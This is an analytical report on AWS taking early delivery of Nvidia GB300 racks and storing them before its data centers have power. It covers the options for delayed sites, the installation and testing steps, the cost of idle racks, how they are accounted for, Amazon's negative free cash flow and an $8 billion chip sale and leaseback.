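Customers' contracts add to the pressure, because AWS has largely sold out its capacity for 2027 and has sold "a good chunk" of 2028, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. However, this statement excludes EC2, the service through which AWS rents out GB300 racks. It shows strong demand for AWS's capacity in general, but is weak evidence that customers have already reserved the racks in the warehouses.

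Rising component prices are a third possible reason. Memory has become much more expensive in 2026. A GB300 rack contains about 40 terabytes of it, half of which is the fast kind that sits beside the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*. If the price of a $3.5 million rack rises by 5% while Amazon waits, Amazon pays $175,000 more. But a buyer can fix the price in the order without taking the rack early, so rising prices are a good reason to order early and a poor reason to store racks. Oracle protects itself in a similar way as a seller, by offering customers fixed prices only once its own costs are locked in and otherwise letting the price change with the cost of parts, according to Converge Digest.

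Kalyanaraman, the AWS infrastructure chief, prefers to spend capital as late as possible, according to 龙, and all this conflicts with that stated preference. The preference makes sense because, at the estimated prices, racks cost $21 million to $29 million per megawatt they draw. A data center without its servers usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and lasts much longer, so it is cheaper to leave a building empty than to leave racks idle.

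Kalyanaraman may still support Early Rack Receipt, because the latest possible delivery date depends on what suppliers will accept. A manager who wants racks in January may have to either take them in September or wait without knowing when the next ones will come.

The research firm Bernstein doubts that anyone can time this well, because power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware all advance at their own pace and are rarely ready at exactly the same time. If each of those five had an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, all five would be ready only 33% of the time. Careful planning can raise the odds, but a company building at dozens of sites will always have some where the racks arrive before the halls are ready and others where they arrive after.

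Companies that depend on loans are less able to buy early because lenders have become less willing to finance some data center projects, Sunil reports. Amazon can outbid these companies partly because it can afford to store racks for a few months.

### Up to three million Nvidia GPUs

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, AWS announced that it would add more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs "starting in 2026". In August, Amazon announced plans for 2 million more in 2027 and 2028, because demand had exceeded its expectations. The two companies will also build data centers with 100,000 GPUs for classified US government work. Those GPUs may be part of the larger total.

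It is uncertain when the first million will all have arrived. AWS planned to bring them online during 2026, according to Compute Forecast's *AWS expands Nvidia GPU deployment for AI infrastructure*. But OKDiario (2026) cites a March Reuters report that Nvidia expected to sell AWS 1 million GPUs by the end of 2027. Amazon itself gives only a starting year.

The August emails fit the later date better. If AWS received $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August and $3 billion worth in each of the next 16 months, it would have spent $53 billion by the end of 2027, enough for 950,000 to 1.27 million GPUs at the estimated prices. That would cover roughly all of the first million, but AWS also expects a large part of the second commitment in 2027. Deliveries would have to rise well above the August forecast unless AWS receives most of the 2 million in 2028.

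TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026) describes both commitments as orders, but Amazon uses the looser phrase "plans to deploy." Neither Amazon nor Nvidia has published how many GPUs AWS must buy, or what it would pay to cancel or postpone a delivery. The total covers AWS's data centers worldwide, while the October reports concerned only the United States.

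### What Amazon can do when a site is late

Amazon has five main choices for racks whose hall is not ready. It can combine them, for instance by storing most of a delivery and sending the rest to another site.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defer delivery | The supplier keeps the racks and the cost | The supplier must agree, and another buyer may take the place |
| Store the racks | They stay close to the site | Amazon's cash is tied up and full testing has to wait |
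| Use another site | The racks can earn money soonest | The site needs spare power, liquid cooling and a suitable network |
| Lease powered space | It avoids the wait for a new grid connection | Few halls are suitable, and leases are long |
| Resell the racks | Amazon recovers much of the cash | The racks contain AWS's own parts, and replacements may be scarce |

**Deferring delivery** works best before assembly starts, when a manufacturer can often give the parts to another customer and move Amazon to a later month. Once the manufacturer has built a rack to Amazon's specifications, it can't sell that rack to anyone else without changing it, so it will probably want payment even if the rack stays on its premises. Early Rack Receipt suggests that Amazon has decided deferral costs it too much, at least for GB300s.

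**Storage** is easy to arrange. Even 1,000 packed racks, a month's delivery at the lower estimated price, might need only about 4,000 square meters with aisles, which is small for an Amazon warehouse. The building must be dry and secure, but the space costs very little compared with the value of the racks. Storage makes sense only if the wait is short or the alternatives are worse. It also depends on a reliable date for when the site will be ready, which at least one AWS team did not have in August.

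**Sending racks to another site** is the best choice if one has room. But a site with spare power usually has its own racks on the way, so moving 100 racks there may leave a different 100 in the warehouse.

The cooling must also suit the racks. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* describes AWS's AI buildings as highly optimized for air cooling, with the same basic design as its ordinary data centers of five years earlier. Many of these buildings hold Trainium chips, including just under a million Trainium2 chips on the largest campus. AWS can add its in-row heat exchangers to such a building, and says liquid-cooled accelerators can share a facility with air-cooled network and storage equipment. A transfer is therefore possible, but crews still have to install the exchangers and find enough power in the right row.

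Engineers also plan cable lengths, network switches and power connections for groups of racks that will stand together. A customer training a large model may need 50 racks on one network, so ten spare positions at each of five campuses are little help. Those positions could still serve customers who run finished models, since that work divides more easily among sites. AWS may also have promised the capacity in a particular region, or bought the racks for a government customer with special security rules.

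**Leasing** makes a landlord with a grid connection responsible for supplying the power. Amazon's lease with Cipher was due to provide its first space about eight months after signing, so a similar lease would not help with a three-month delay. Space that is ready sooner is hard to find. In mid-2025 the property firm JLL found that only about 2% of leased data center space in North America was vacant, and much of that would not have suited racks drawing 140 kW each.

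**Reselling** a rack is harder than reselling a GPU card. Amazon says all of AWS's Nvidia servers use its Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) network and its Nitro system, which handles security, storage and networking on Amazon's own cards. Tom's Hardware reports that CoreWeave's first GB300 racks use Nvidia's InfiniBand network instead. Their cooling may also differ. The CoreWeave rack in ServeTheHome's *Dell and CoreWeave Show Off First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack* has a coolant distribution unit at the bottom, while AWS's heat exchanger stands beside its racks. A buyer would probably have to replace some of the network hardware, retest everything and persuade Nvidia to support the result.

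Amazon plans to sell about $8 billion worth of its Nvidia AI chips and lease them back, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back*. A separate company, in which Amazon would own no stake, would buy them mostly with borrowed money, according to 龙's account of the original Financial Times report.

The $8 billion figure equals the value of the racks AWS expected in August and September, probably by coincidence. The Financial Times's sources said the chips in the sale were already installed in more than ten data centers across five states, but the newspaper did not say whether they were GB300s. The sale would give Amazon cash and move some of the financial risk to investors, but it would not supply power for the racks still waiting.

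### How Nvidia's next generation affects the choices

The longer a GB300 rack goes uninstalled, the more likely it is to compete for space with its successor, Vera Rubin. The 2 million additional GPUs include Blackwell Ultra chips, which the GB300 uses, as well as Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips, according to Compute Forecast. AWS will therefore receive several generations within two years.

Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs, but estimates of their power draw run from about 190 to 230 kW. Take a hall with 20 MW for its servers:

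| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 140 kW | 190 to 230 kW |
| Racks the hall can run | 142 | 86 to 105 |
| Peak FP4 computing per rack | 1.1 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| Peak FP4 computing in the hall | 156 exaflops | 310 to 378 exaflops |

An exaflop here is a billion billion calculations a second. By Nvidia's peak figures, Rubin racks would do about twice as much computing with the same power. Real workloads rarely reach the peak, and the advantage will vary from model to model. But if AWS is short of power, it has a strong reason to install Rubin racks in a newly powered hall, even when GB300s are stored nearby.

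A sensible planner would ignore what Amazon has already paid for the stored racks and compare the future earnings and costs of each option. GB300s in a warehouse can be running within weeks and cost nothing more to buy. Rubin racks may earn more per megawatt, but Amazon has to buy them and may wait months for them. The GB300s are the better choice if the delay has been short. After a year, their best use may be in halls that cannot support newer racks.

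Rubin racks also have different building requirements. Nvidia designed Rubin's computing trays to be cooled entirely by liquid, without fans, while GB300 racks still need air for part of their heat. A hall that depends on AWS's in-row heat exchangers would have to remove even more heat through its air system. In 2025 Nvidia also announced plans for Rubin Ultra racks drawing up to 600 kW, and for data centers that distribute power as 800-volt direct current. A hall designed for those racks would need different power equipment for a GB300, so some halls opening in 2028 may not suit the racks Amazon is buying now.

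### Installing and testing the racks

AWS sells a small system called Outposts for customers who want its servers in their own buildings. The racks arrive fully assembled, and AWS staff roll them into place and connect them to power and the network. A GB300 rack also arrives largely assembled, but it needs coolant, far more power and many more network links. AWS's crews are also fairly new to installing liquid-cooled racks. The GB200 servers AWS introduced in 2025 were its first liquid-cooled hardware deployed at scale, according to CRN Asia's *AWS unleashes new Nvidia Blackwell-based servers for advanced AI tasks*.

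AWS does not publish how long each step takes, so the times below are rough estimates for about 100 racks in a hall that has already passed its own tests.

| Step | Typical time | Common faults |
|---|---|---|
| Move racks from the warehouse | 1 to 2 days | Loose parts, shock damage, condensation |
| Position them and connect power | 1 to 2 days | Wrong connectors, faulty power shelves |
| Connect and fill the cooling | 1 to 2 days | Leaks, trapped air, debris |
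| Connect the network | 3 to 10 days | Dirty fiber ends, cables in the wrong port |
| Update software and run burn-in | 2 to 7 days | Failing GPUs, memory errors, bad NVLink connections |
| Test the group and release it | 3 to 10 days | Slow links, software mismatches |

The total is roughly two to five weeks. Crews can shorten it by wiring one row while they test another, but one persistent fault can add considerable time. In one fast example, training began on xAI's first Memphis cluster in 2024 just 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia. xAI had designed the whole site around that cluster, which used an older generation of GPUs.

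**Transport.** A truck can carry about ten packed racks before it reaches the usual US weight limit, so one load is worth $30 million to $40 million. AWS expected $3 billion worth of racks each month after August, enough to fill about 75 to 100 trucks. Manufacturers secure the racks on shock-absorbing pallets and usually ship them without coolant, which could leak or freeze. Crews have to let a cold rack warm up before switching it on, because moisture from the hall's warm air can condense on the electronics.

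Storing racks near the site avoids a wait for delivery from the factory, which might take a few days by truck or several weeks by sea. Amazon is also moving some rack production closer. Its supplier Wiwynn is expanding a factory in Socorro, Texas, that builds and assembles server racks for Amazon's US data centers (Amazon, 2026), though the announcement does not mention Nvidia racks. Nearby storage can therefore save days or weeks once the power is on, which supports Amazon's defense of the practice but does not by itself explain a wait of several months.

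Crews roll each rack into its marked place, bolt it down and connect it to the busway overhead. They check the voltage and the order of the electrical phases before switching on the power shelves. They can usually correct mistakes quickly, but a rack with a connector for a different type of busway may have to wait for a part that costs very little compared with the rack.

Technicians connect the rack's coolant supply and return hoses and test for leaks, often with pressurized gas before adding liquid. They then fill the rack, push out trapped air and check the flow. A bubble or piece of debris can block the narrow channels above one chip while the rest of the rack stays cool. That chip slows down to prevent heat damage, so the fault may first look like a software problem.

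The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips had delayed racks of the previous generation, the GB200, and that Nvidia's suppliers had since made progress on these problems. GB300 racks share much of that design, so their makers and AWS could apply what they had learned.

The manufacturer installs more than 5,000 copper cables for the NVLink connections inside the rack, but AWS has to connect the rack to others. Each of its GB200 systems has up to 28.8 terabits per second of EFA networking, according to CRN Asia, or 400 gigabits for each of the 72 GPUs. In a hall with 142 such racks, that is equivalent to more than 10,000 links at that speed. Dust on the end of one fiber can make a link slow or unreliable without cutting it off, and crews can find such faults only by testing every link under load.

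Operators run new equipment at full load before any customer uses it, a step called burn-in, because electronics fail more often in their first days than in the following months. Test programs keep the GPUs and memory busy while engineers watch for errors, high temperatures and sudden shutdowns. If a tray fails, technicians replace it and repeat the test. The rack needs full power and cooling during burn-in, so at a site that is still short of power, the test uses electricity that AWS could otherwise use to run servers for customers.

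AWS has not published its tests for GB300 racks. Amazon says that before reusing components in its data centers, technicians simulate the stress of normal operation, run programs that check each function, and measure how well data passes through fiber connections. Tests of new racks should check the same things on a much larger scale.

A rack can pass every test alone and still perform badly with others, so engineers also test racks in groups. They make hundreds or thousands of GPUs exchange data at the same time, as they would when training a model. At many points in training, every GPU has to wait for the slowest one, so a single bad link can slow the whole group. These faults take the longest to find because every machine may still be running.

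Some competitors have made the whole process much faster. Microsoft told investors in mid-2026 that it had cut the time from a GPU's arrival to its first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions over the previous year. Oracle reported cutting the time from rack delivery to revenue by 60% in several months. Neither gave the number of days, so Oracle's 60% cut could mean going from 100 days to 40 or from 50 to 20. Oracle's figure may also include time spent waiting for a building. If Amazon measured from delivery too, Early Rack Receipt would make its time look longer, because racks now arrive earlier.

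Amazon first has to accept the racks from its supplier. If it used to pay after installation, it could withhold payment until a rack worked. Now it has to rely more on the warranty and on the supplier's wish to keep Amazon as a customer. A large customer may then run its own tests before accepting the capacity from AWS, and the contract determines whether billing starts before or after those tests.

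AWS then adds the racks to EC2 for customers to rent. More parts will fail once the racks are in use. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs of an older type, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. At that rate, a group of 72 GPUs would have an interruption about every four weeks.

AWS's SageMaker HyperPod service automatically replaces a faulty server with another connected to the same NVLink system, according to Futurum Group's *Can AWS's New AI Infrastructure Offering Stand Out from Its Competitors?* This works only if a spare is available. If a customer rents 16 of a rack's 18 computing trays and AWS keeps the other two as spares, the customer loses little time to a failure, but AWS can rent out only 64 of the rack's 72 GPUs.

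## What it costs to own racks that are not running

A rack in a warehouse ties up cash that Amazon could have spent on something else. Amazon also either pays interest on borrowed money or gives up interest on its own. Meanwhile, the rack loses value as faster chips come out, and AWS cannot bill anyone for it.

### One rack for one month

We assume that a GB300 rack costs $4 million, the top of the usual estimates, that capital costs 5% a year, and that the rack loses its value evenly over five years. For revenue, we use the October 2026 rent for Nvidia's B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, which an index by the data company Silicon Data put at $6.01 per GPU-hour.

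| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cash tied up | Price of the rack | $4 million until it starts earning |
| Interest | 5% of $4 million, divided by 12 | $16,700 a month |
| Loss of value | $4 million divided by 60 months | $66,700 a month |
| Revenue not earned | 72 GPUs × 730 hours × $6.01 | $316,000 a month |

Adding these up would count some losses twice. The $4 million is not itself a loss, because Amazon still owns the rack. The lost revenue overlaps with the interest and the loss of value. A rack's value comes from the rent it will bring in, so it falls mostly because the owner has less rent left to collect. Interest and loss of value come to about $83,000 a month, which is roughly what the rack has to earn after running costs to justify its price. The revenue figure is an estimate of what the rack could have earned.

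### Better figures for price, interest and loss of value

The closest published hardware price is an estimate by Modal, a company that rents out AI computing. Deutscher reports that Modal estimates $60,000 to $70,000 for a Grace Blackwell unit with two GPUs and one CPU. A GB300 rack holds 36 units of this type, so its main chips would cost $2.2 million to $2.5 million at that price. The estimate leaves out the switches, the cooling and the rest of the rack, and it may be for the version before Blackwell Ultra. It is consistent with $3 million to $4 million for a complete rack but does not narrow that range. At $3 million, the interest and the loss of value would each be a quarter lower than at $4 million.

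At the end of 2025, Amazon had about $106 billion in money market funds and debt securities, earning an average of about 3.9%, according to the annual report it filed in February (Amazon, 2026). At that rate, a $4 million rack costs Amazon $13,100 a month in lost interest. The assumed 5% is probably closer to the cost now, because Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $128.9 billion in June 2026. The exact rate matters little, since even at 8% the interest would be less than $27,000 a month.

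Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over five to six years in its accounts. In 2024 it lengthened their assumed life from five years to six. In 2025 it shortened the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, according to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. A six-year life would reduce the loss of value to $55,600 a month.

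Market prices do not fall evenly, though, and in 2026 rents rose. The B200 index climbed 40% from a low of $4.29 in January to $6.01 in October, close to its March high of $6.11. A company that stored B200s from January to October lost nine months of rent but could then rent them out for more than in January. The actual loss of value during those months was probably well below $66,700 a rack.

Once Vera Rubin racks arrive in large numbers, a GB300 rack stored in a warehouse may lose more value in a few months than it did in the previous year.

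One way to estimate the cost of an idle rack is to count each month in storage as a month lost from a five-year economic life. This is correct if newer chips will make the rack uncompetitive by a certain date, however little it has run. It overstates the loss if the rack's life depends mostly on wear, because a rack without power hardly wears out.

### Why the rental index overstates what AWS loses

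The index measures spot rents, the prices customers pay for immediate use without a long commitment, and excludes AWS and the other largest cloud companies. In July, Jassy told investors that customers usually contract AI capacity for at least five years (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). A customer that commits for five years normally pays less per hour than one that needs GPUs immediately during a shortage.

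The $316,000 also assumes that someone rents all 72 GPUs for every hour of the month, although AWS may keep some as spares. AWS would have to pay its running costs out of this revenue, including about $10,000 a month for electricity to run and cool the rack, at the average US industrial price.

AWS could probably charge more for the GPUs in a GB300 than for B200s on the same terms, however, because they are faster and have more memory.

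Jassy also said that servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years, which allows a better estimate. If a $4 million rack pays back its price in 36 months, it earns about $111,000 a month after running costs, or $2.11 per GPU-hour. A two-year payback would mean $167,000 a month. At the spot rent, the rack would pay for itself in about 13 months. Jassy was defending record spending at the time, so he had good reason to mention a payback that fast if AWS was achieving it. But his figure covers AWS's servers in general, and GB300s may do better or worse.

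A delay may also postpone revenue rather than eliminate it. Suppose a customer has signed a five-year contract that brings AWS $111,000 a month after running costs, and the term begins when the rack starts running. A one-month delay moves all 60 payments back by a month, which costs AWS about $24,000 at 5% interest. If the contract instead ends on a fixed date, AWS loses the full $111,000 for that month.

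| What happens to the month's revenue | Cost of a one-month delay |
|---|---|
| The customer waits and still pays for five years | $24,000 |
| AWS loses a month's earnings, at a three-year payback | $111,000 |
| AWS loses a month's spot rent, before running costs | $316,000 |

Amazon's customer contracts are private, so it is unclear which of the first two cases is more common, or whether AWS owes compensation when it delivers capacity late. The third case would apply only to racks that AWS meant to rent out at short notice.

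### What early ownership adds

Most of the lost revenue comes from the data center being late, so AWS would lose it under either purchasing practice. Nobody can rent racks meant for a hall without power, whether the racks are in Amazon's warehouse or the supplier's. Early Rack Receipt adds interest costs and the risk that the racks lose value before they start running.

A $4 million rack that waits four months for power costs about $67,000 in interest. If it loses value at a steady rate, it loses another $267,000 in that time, but that loss is a cost of buying early only if Amazon could have bought the same rack for less four months later. With memory prices rising in 2026, it might have had to pay more.

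The benefit of storing a rack is that it is available when the power comes on. If Amazon had declined it and then had to wait for another, AWS would lose about $111,000 for each month without a rack after the power came on. Counting only interest, storing a rack for four months is worthwhile if it saves AWS more than about 18 days of waiting for a replacement. Counting the full loss of value too, it has to save three months. Buyers in a tight market can easily wait that long for new racks, so storing them is defensible even at sites that are months late. It becomes hard to defend if a site is a year late or if Amazon could have replaced the racks quickly.

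At the scale described in the August emails, Amazon would receive $3 billion worth of racks in a month. Each month those racks sat idle would cost it $12.5 million in interest, plus $50 million in lost value if they depreciated at a steady rate.

### How a stored rack appears in the accounts

When Amazon takes ownership of a rack, it records the rack as an asset at cost. This does not reduce its profit, because the company has exchanged cash, or a promise to pay, for something of equal value. Amazon deducts the cost from profit later through depreciation, an annual charge that spreads the price evenly over the rack's useful life. A $4 million rack with a five-year life reduces profit by $800,000 a year.

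Depreciation normally begins when an asset is ready for use. Until then, companies usually record it as construction in progress, the accounting category for assets not yet in service. 龙 writes that most racks waiting in warehouses across the industry are probably in this category. Amazon has not said where it records its own.

A rack that waits eight months may therefore barely affect reported profit during that time, even though Amazon is bearing the costs described above. Some of the interest may not appear as an expense either, because US accounting rules have companies add part of their interest costs to the recorded cost of assets they are still building, which is called capitalizing interest. It is unclear whether a finished rack in a warehouse qualifies. The interest Amazon paid in cash on its debt, excluding capitalized interest, fell from $1.86 billion in 2024 to $1.46 billion in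 2025, although its long-term debt rose by about a quarter. Possible reasons include more capitalized interest and the timing of payments.

AWS's operating income rose to $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.4 billion a year earlier. For the same reasons, this increase is weak evidence about how much of its hardware is idle.

The amount in construction in progress is more informative, but it is also a broad total. Amazon (2026) gives these figures, before depreciation:

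| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction in progress | $46.6 billion | $71.7 billion | 54% |
| Servers and networking equipment | $113.2 billion | $172.5 billion | 52% |
| All property and equipment | $394.1 billion | $534.1 billion | 36% |

Construction in progress grew at almost the same rate as servers and networking equipment, as one would expect from a company that is building faster. The figures show no sign of an unusual stock of unused hardware at the end of 2025, but they predate the August emails by eight months. Construction in progress can also include half-built data centers and retail warehouses, which Amazon does not separate from servers. All $5 billion of the racks expected in August would equal only 7% of the 2025 total, so an outsider might not notice them.

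Amazon's next annual report, due around February 2027, should give the figure for the end of 2026. If construction in progress has grown much faster than the servers in use, more equipment may be waiting to be used, though many unfinished halls would also raise construction in progress.

Quarterly figures are more recent but less detailed. Amazon's property and equipment, after depreciation, rose from $357.0 billion at the end of 2025 to $446.0 billion in June 2026. AWS accounted for 76% of the additions in the second quarter. These totals include both running and idle servers.

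Amazon can also record a rack in its accounts before paying for it. The amount it owed for property and equipment it had already acquired rose by $7.0 billion in 2024 and by another $10.2 billion in 2025. Amazon might therefore not have paid until the autumn for racks it received in August.

### Amazon's cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. When Amazon pays for a rack that sits in storage, its free cash flow immediately falls by the full price, long before the purchase reduces profit.

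The outflow was $7.6 billion for the 12 months to June 2026, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026). Amazon reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September. The next table shows how quickly spending overtook cash from operations.

| 12 months to | Cash from operations | Purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
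| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | -$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | -$42.4 billion |

In September, AWS finance chief John Felton joked that Kalyanaraman had turned free cash flow negative. According to 龙, Kalyanaraman did not dispute this and said he expected cash flow to stay negative for the next few years or so. He was speaking to staff, not giving official guidance, but his forecast is consistent with Amazon's expectation, also reported by 龙, that its capital expenditure will rise significantly again in 2027.

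Amazon's free cash flow was already negative in June, before the August deliveries, so receiving racks early did not push it below zero. The early deliveries may have made the next quarter worse, though. If Amazon received the expected $8 billion worth of racks in August and September and paid for all of them by the end of September, they would account for 23% of the $34.8 billion decline in free cash flow since June. The share is probably smaller, since suppliers may have extended some credit and Amazon would have paid for some of the racks that quarter anyway.

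Total spending has grown much more than that. Amazon's capital expenditure was $53.1 billion in the second quarter and $75.9 billion in the third. In July it raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). The extra $20 billion therefore buys little or no additional capacity. The plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

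Jassy answered the main objection to this spending in his letter to Amazon shareholders, months before the October reports. He attributed weak free cash flow to rapid growth and to the gap of 6 to 24 months between spending the money and billing customers. Data centers last more than 30 years, and chips and servers last five to six. He expects attractive returns a couple of years after the equipment enters service, and says Amazon went through the same cycle when AWS first grew.

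Free cash flow can stay negative even if every purchase is profitable. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers in its first year, and each year's purchases return a third of their cost annually for five years, starting the year after purchase.

| Year | Free cash flow if spending stays flat | Free cash flow if spending grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -$100 million | -$100 million |
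| 2 | -$67 million | -$117 million |
| 3 | -$33 million | -$142 million |
| 4 | $0 | -$179 million |
| 5 | +$33 million | -$235 million |

The servers are equally profitable in both cases. Amazon plans to spend 71% more in 2026 than it did in 2025, so we should expect an outflow even if Jassy is right about the returns, and the outflow can't confirm that he is.

His argument depends on the equipment entering service, and racks stored in a warehouse have not. Chips would normally fall at the short end of his 6-to-24-month range because they are installed last. Storing them for a long time moves some of Amazon's most expensive and shortest-lived purchases toward the long end.

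Amazon has some protection against weak demand. Jassy wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial part of the capacity that the 2026 spending would create. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, however much it uses (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). But a minimum payment of this kind may not help if AWS cannot deliver the capacity.

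Investors have become less patient. Amazon's shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading in July, when the company first reported the negative figure. They fell 7% after the October results, though weak retail and advertising sales also contributed.

### The $8 billion sale and leaseback

Amazon plans to recover cash from some of its Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips through an $8 billion sale and leaseback, the Financial Times reported on 2 October. The separate company buying the chips would sell investors an equity stake of up to 10% and borrow the rest.

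Amazon would receive most of the chips' price at once and pay rent over several years. Amazon offsets equipment purchases with proceeds from equipment sales when it calculates free cash flow, so a sale could improve the reported figure by up to $8 billion. The later rent would reduce Amazon's cash, and some of it might never appear in free cash flow. Amazon warns that the measure leaves out repayments of debt principal and that the company's mix of purchases and leases may change.

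The deal would take the chips and the new company's debt off Amazon's balance sheet, according to Deutscher. Credit rating agencies could then see Amazon as less indebted. But Amazon has to record most leases longer than a year as liabilities, so part of the obligation would still appear on its balance sheet. If the lease covered most of the chips' useful life, US accounting rules would generally treat the deal as a loan, and the chips would stay on Amazon's books. The terms that would decide this are not public.

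Amazon has since applied the same idea to whole sites. In November, AWS agreed to sell two data center campuses to the investment firm Blackstone and lease them back for an initial 12 years, according to ServerNews' *AWS продаст Blackstone два кампуса ЦОД и тут же арендует их* (2026).

龙 suggests that these chips might be the racks in the warehouses, because the total matches the deliveries forecast for August and September, and news of the sale came two days after September ended. If so, Amazon would be asking investors to buy hardware it had nowhere to run.

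This is unlikely because the Financial Times reported that the chips were already installed. Amazon had also bought only some of them and leased the others, according to the Reuters summary in KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors*. Early Rack Receipt makes Amazon the owner, so the leased chips are unlikely to have arrived that way. By 2 October, Amazon had been talking to investors for several weeks, and some of the September racks might not even have arrived.

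The wording is slightly ambiguous. KSL describes the chips both as ones Amazon "is installing" and as already installed, so a few may still have been waiting for power or tests. "Grace Blackwell" can mean either the GB200 or the GB300. The only evidence for the suggestion is that the totals match, and both are round numbers.

Selling chips that are running could still indirectly help Amazon pay for idle racks, because it can spend the proceeds however it likes.

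## How much hardware is waiting, and whether power or demand is the cause

Amazon has not published how many racks are in its warehouses or how long they stay there, but a rough estimate is possible because the August emails give the value of the racks AWS expected to receive each month.

At $4 million each, $3 billion buys 750 racks, which hold 54,000 GPUs and draw 105 MW at 140 kW a rack. AWS added an average of about 325 MW of power a month in 2025, so one month's racks would use about a third of that, or slightly more with cooling. The rest has to power Amazon's own Trainium chips, ordinary servers and every new AWS data center outside the United States.

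### From monthly deliveries to a stock of racks

When racks arrive and leave at a steady rate, the number in storage equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If 750 racks arrive each month and each stays for two months, 1,500 are in storage at any time. The next table applies this formula to the August forecast, assuming that every rack waits.

| Average wait | Value in storage | Racks | GPUs | Power needed to run them |
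|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $0.7 billion | 170 | 12,500 | 24 MW |
| 1 month | $3 billion | 750 | 54,000 | 105 MW |
| 3 months | $9 billion | 2,250 | 162,000 | 315 MW |
| 6 months | $18 billion | 4,500 | 324,000 | 630 MW |

Early Rack Receipt was new in August, so Amazon cannot yet have built up the stock shown in the last row. If deliveries matched the forecast, AWS received $5 billion worth of racks in August and $3 billion worth in each of the next three months. If it had installed none of them, it would have had $14 billion worth, or 3,500 racks, in storage at the end of November. The real figure is probably far lower, because AWS was installing AI hardware quickly throughout those months.

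The same stock can also come from very different situations. If three-quarters of the racks go straight into a hall and the rest wait four months, the average wait is one month and the stock is worth $3 billion, the same as if every rack had waited a month. A one-month wait for every rack would be routine, but a four-month wait for a quarter of them would mean that some sites had problems.

The August forecast was $2 billion higher than the forecast for later months, which may be a clue to the average wait. When a company starts taking ownership of racks earlier, its first month includes both the normal deliveries and the finished racks that suppliers were already holding. If that explains the whole $2 billion, suppliers were holding about 20 days' worth of racks when the process began. Deliveries also vary from month to month for other reasons, so this is only a hint that the typical wait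 was then closer to weeks than to half a year.

A better estimate would need the number of racks that arrived, the share that went into storage and the dates on which AWS installed them. The price per rack matters less, because assuming $3 million instead of $4 million would raise the number of racks by a third but leave the dollar value in storage unchanged.

### How a buffer differs from a surplus

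Amazon would keep some racks in storage even if every site had power on time. A few weeks' supply lets installation crews keep working when a truck is late. At $3 billion a month, two to four weeks' supply is worth $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion.

Racks also bring in no revenue while crews install and test them. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies took about a month to bring Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks into production, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. If a GB300 rack also took two months, Amazon would own about $6 billion worth of racks that were not yet in production, even without a power shortage. That estimate is probably too high for late 2026, since the two-month figure seems to describe the first racks of an unfamiliar design. But it suggests that a few billion dollars' worth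 of waiting hardware would be normal for a buyer of Amazon's size, while $14 billion worth would be unusual.

Whether the stock of uninstalled racks is growing is more informative than its size. A buffer levels off because AWS installs racks as fast as they arrive, oldest first, while a surplus keeps growing. If 750 racks arrived each month and AWS installed only 600, the stock would grow by $600 million a month and reach $7.2 billion after a year.

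Amazon should be able to correct a surplus within a few months. Jassy said on a podcast in October that data centers need money about two years before servers can go into them, but that Amazon can often order the servers just a few months ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). If a substation is a year late, Amazon can therefore order fewer racks for that site or send later racks elsewhere. If the stock were still growing in the spring of 2027, the likely reasons would be purchase commitments that Amazon could not get out of or a decision to stockpile. The August email forecast $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future", which suggests a settled policy but doesn't show whether the stock is a buffer or a surplus.

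### An accelerator every 14 seconds

On Amazon's earnings call on 29 October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is about 6,200 a day, or 185,000 in 30 days, which is more than three times the 54,000 GPUs in a month's GB300 deliveries. At first sight, this seems fast enough to keep up with deliveries.

The figure of one chip every 14 seconds almost certainly includes Trainium. Jassy said "accelerator", according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, and D'Innocenzio uses "AI chip", and both terms cover Amazon's own chips. AWS's announced plans for Nvidia hardware are also too small to account for that rate. AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, which would take only 11 months to install at that rate. If all the chips were in GB300 racks, a month's installations would draw 360 MW before cooling, more than all the power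 AWS added in an average month of 2025.

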